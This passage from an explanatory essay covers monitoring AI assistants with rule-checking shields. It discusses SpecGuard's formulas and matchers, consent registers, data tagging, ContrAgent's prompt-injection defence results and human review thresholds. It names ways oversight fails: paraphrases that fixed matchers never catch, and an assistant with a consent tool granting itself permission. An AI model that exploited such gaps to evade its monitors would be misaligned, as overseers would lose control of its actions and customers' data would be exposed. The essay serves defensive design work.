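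Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. With MENTOR, this share rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini across four fields, and by 3 to 14 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the gain must come from the suggestions, so the figures don't measure label quality. In a comparison of labellers, open-weight models did poorly, while GPT-4.1 mini was good enough. A small open-weight model matched GPT-4.1 mini after training on labels from GPT-4.1.

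The bank could use such a labeller for the replies of other companies' software. But MENTOR doesn't check what an agent writes to people, and Anand and colleagues say it isn't suitable for tasks that require interacting with people. It therefore doesn't solve `procedure` or the problem of consent that a customer gives partway through a session.

### Narrow observations instead of one broad judgement

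*SpecGuard* uses rules about conversations, so it can't avoid interpreting text. Instead, it splits each broad judgement into smaller ones. It has no proposition for "the assistant gave harmful help". It has 15 narrower ones, of which six describe the user's message, seven describe the reply and two describe the history. Ten formulas combine them into forbidden patterns, such as this one:

`F(harmful_objective and execution_request and substantive_content and procedural_detail and not effective_refusal)`

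The monitor raises an alarm when a pattern of propositions occurs, and no single proposition is enough. Every pattern requires some help from the assistant, so a suspicious question alone does not raise an alarm. Four formulas cover one exchange, and six cover two consecutive exchanges.

This would help with the worst problem of Rule 2: one misread question restricts the rest of the session. SpecGuard's formulas require the help to come with the harmful request, in the next exchange, or in a conversation that still concerns a harmful objective. However, they may not match when a user establishes a harmful objective and later asks for an innocent-looking piece of it.

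Requiring several observations also increases misses. If the labeller independently misses each of the four facts in the formula above 5% of the time, it misses at least one of them 18.5% of the time. SpecGuard compensates with alternative patterns, and it found most of the violations in three test sets. For comparison, the table includes the guard model with the highest F1 on each set:

| Test set | SpecGuard: found | SpecGuard: false alarms | Best guard model: found | Best guard model: false alarms |
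|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% | 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% | 0.9% |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% | 6.5% |

The comparison favours SpecGuard, because the guard models saw each exchange separately and attacks in these sets unfold over several turns. The false-alarm rate on the English set would also be a serious problem in practice. If one session in 1,000 contained a violation, there would be about 110 false alarms for each correct alarm. Ordinary banking questions would probably cause fewer false alarms, since the conversations in this set come from safety tests.

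An ablation compared results with and without the six formulas about consecutive exchanges, using the same labels. Adding these formulas to the other four caught 172 more violations in the English set, with 14 more false alarms, and 184 more in SafeMTData, with 5 more false alarms. In the Chinese set, it caught only 25 more, with 1 more false alarm. The temporal rules therefore helped here, even with imperfect labels.

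SpecGuard labels the propositions with 52 fixed text matchers, which look for words, phrases and structures such as numbered steps. Six more matchers link the results. The matchers need no language model, take about 14 milliseconds per exchange on a laptop processor, and always give the same text the same label. They also record which words triggered each label, so an engineer can trace a false alarm.

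But a matcher can give the same wrong label every time. *SpecGuard* proves that its monitor handles the labels it receives correctly, but the proofs "do not assume error-free natural-language AP activation", where AP means atomic proposition. It gives no miss rate for any single proposition. The matchers remove random labelling errors but leave consistent ones, largely on phrasings that nobody anticipated. The test attacks come from existing benchmarks, so nobody had adapted them to these matchers. An attacker who found a paraphrase that none of the matchers recognised could use it every time, and *SpecGuard* acknowledges that publishing the rules could help people evade them. For weapons uplift, fixed matchers are therefore better as an addition to a trained classifier than as a replacement.

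### Recording consent instead of inferring it

Some events need no interpretation if the software records them when they happen. Ferrando (2026) writes in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a model's statement that an action is approved "is not approval evidence". Similarly, a classifier's output that a customer consented is not evidence of consent.

The bank's app could show the customer the recipient and the draft, with a button to approve the email. When she presses it, the app writes an entry in a consent register. The shield checks for the entry before it releases the email. If she withdraws her consent, the app deletes the entry, which also solves the problem that `O consent` never lapses.

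The app has to write the entry itself, because an assistant with a tool for recording consent could give itself permission. The entry must also name the recipient and the data. Ferrando warns that otherwise approval for one task can become indistinguishable from approval for another.

In the earlier example of a 20-turn session without consent, the account number leaked 22% of the time. With the button, only a miss on `personal_data` can cause a leak, so the figure falls to 5%. However, customers who have already said yes in the chat must also press the button. The button records only that the customer pressed it, and people often press buttons without reading. The bank's lawyers, rather than a classifier, would then have to decide whether a press counts as consent.

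Tags can do something similar for `personal_data`. The bank's database already knows which fields hold names and account numbers, so it can tag them when the assistant reads them. The shield then has three ways to use the tags:

- **Match the values.** It blocks an external email that contains a tagged value. This catches a copied account number but not a description of the teacher on Mill Lane.
- **Block everything afterwards.** Once the assistant has read tagged data, it can send no external email without consent. This catches paraphrases of those data too, but in the bank's five-step session it would have blocked the harmless request for a refund form at step 2.
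- **Use templates.** The assistant picks a standard email, and code fills the gaps from the database. Code then knows whether the email contains a customer's data. The assistant can't write anything of its own, since even one free-text gap would bring the classifier back.

ContrAgent offers some evidence on matching values, although it tags incoming rather than outgoing data. On AgentDojo's recorded attacks, it marked values as untrusted if they came from content the agent had read, and it blocked actions that targeted those values. This cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent completed only one fewer task when there was no attack. However, the monitor had a list of legitimate targets for each task, which a bank would rarely have. The paper also notes that matching doesn't track information the model has reworded.

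### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Where the bank still needs a classifier, it can set each threshold in the safe direction given by the polarity result and let the labeller answer "unsure". How much work this creates depends on when a person has to resolve the "unsure" answers.

Suppose that 1,000 sessions each contain 20 customer messages and end with a draft of one external email. In 100 sessions the email contains personal data. Of those customers, 60 have consented in one message and 40 haven't consented at all. Nobody consents in the other 900 sessions. The labeller leans towards reporting personal data and against reporting consent:

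| | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email with personal data | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| Email without | 1% | 6% | 93% |
| Message that gives consent | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Message that doesn't | 0.1% | 2% | 97.9% |

If staff reviewed every unsure label, they would read about 484 items (416 messages and 68 emails). Most of this work would be wasted, because most of those sessions end with an email that clearly contains no personal data.

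The shield can instead wait until the assistant tries to send the email, and call a person only if the verdict on Rule 3 depends on an unsure label. If the email clearly contains no personal data, or the customer clearly consented, the other label doesn't matter. If the errors are independent, two situations remain:

| Situation | Reviews |
|---|---|
| The email contains personal data, but consent is unsure | 28 |
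| The email is unsure, and consent is not established | 61 |
| Total | 89 |

Waiting cuts the number of reviews by more than four-fifths without changing the rule. Of the 40 emails that would break the rule, about 1.2 still get through, mostly because of false reports of consent. This assumes the reviewers are always right. If they wrongly approved 5% of the violations they saw, about 2 would get through.

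Combining this with the consent button removes the staff reviews. The app shows the draft to the customer whenever the email's label is "yes" or "unsure", which happens in 162 sessions. If customers read the drafts and decline those they object to, only the 0.4 emails that the labeller wrongly marks "no" get through. In 63 of these sessions, the email is harmless and the customer is interrupted unnecessarily.

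A reviewer also needs more information than the labeller had. Ferrando proves that if two sessions look the same to a monitor but require different verdicts, no monitor can judge both correctly. Blocking both is safe but stops a harmless action. A reviewer who sees only "Customer 48213 finds the new app confusing" has the same problem, so the review screen has to show who the recipient is and what records the recipient holds.

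Rule 2 can use reviews but not the button, because the bank can't ask a user whether his question is an attempt to build a weapon. If the labeller is unsure about 2% of harmless messages, 1,000 harmless sessions of 100 messages produce 2,000 doubtful labels. Suppose the assistant drafts a possible procedure in 5% of sessions, regardless of the labels. If the shield calls a person only when such a draft follows a doubtful label, staff have to review at most about 43 sessions. But each of those customers has to wait, and the reviewer has to know enough chemistry to judge the answer.

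### The three rules rewritten

With templates and a consent register, the bank can split Rule 1 into two parts:

`G((send_external and template) implies not customer_field)`
`G((send_external and not template) implies not personal_data)`

Rule 3 also splits in two, and the register replaces `O consent`:

`G((send_external and template and customer_field) implies consent_registered)`
`G((send_external and not template and personal_data) implies consent_registered)`

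The register now stores the information that the monitor used to keep. Ordinary code updates the register, so no model has to decide whether consent is in force.

For Rule 2, the bank can replace the broad request label with two narrower ones and define `procedural_detail` without reference to the policy:

`G((harmful_objective and execution_request) implies G not procedural_detail)`

| Rule | Labels from code or recorded events | Labels that need a classifier or a person |
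|---|---|---|
| 1 | send_external, template, customer_field | personal_data, for free-text emails only |
| 2 | none | harmful_objective, execution_request, procedural_detail |
| 3 | send_external, template, customer_field, consent_registered | personal_data, for free-text emails only |

If four-fifths of external emails switch to templates, and leaks had been equally common in those emails and the rest, the expected number of leaks under Rule 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.1 per 1,000 emails. A bank that banned free-text external email could enforce Rules 1 and 3 without a classifier.

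No similar change works for Rule 2, because both the danger and the evidence for it are in the meaning of the text. Code can record that a user is a vetted researcher, but it can't determine whether an answer would help someone make a nerve agent. The bank can avoid this problem only by limiting its assistant to a list of approved answers about banking. The developer of a general-purpose assistant can't do that, because chemistry students use it too, so every proposition in the rule needs a classifier or a person to decide it.
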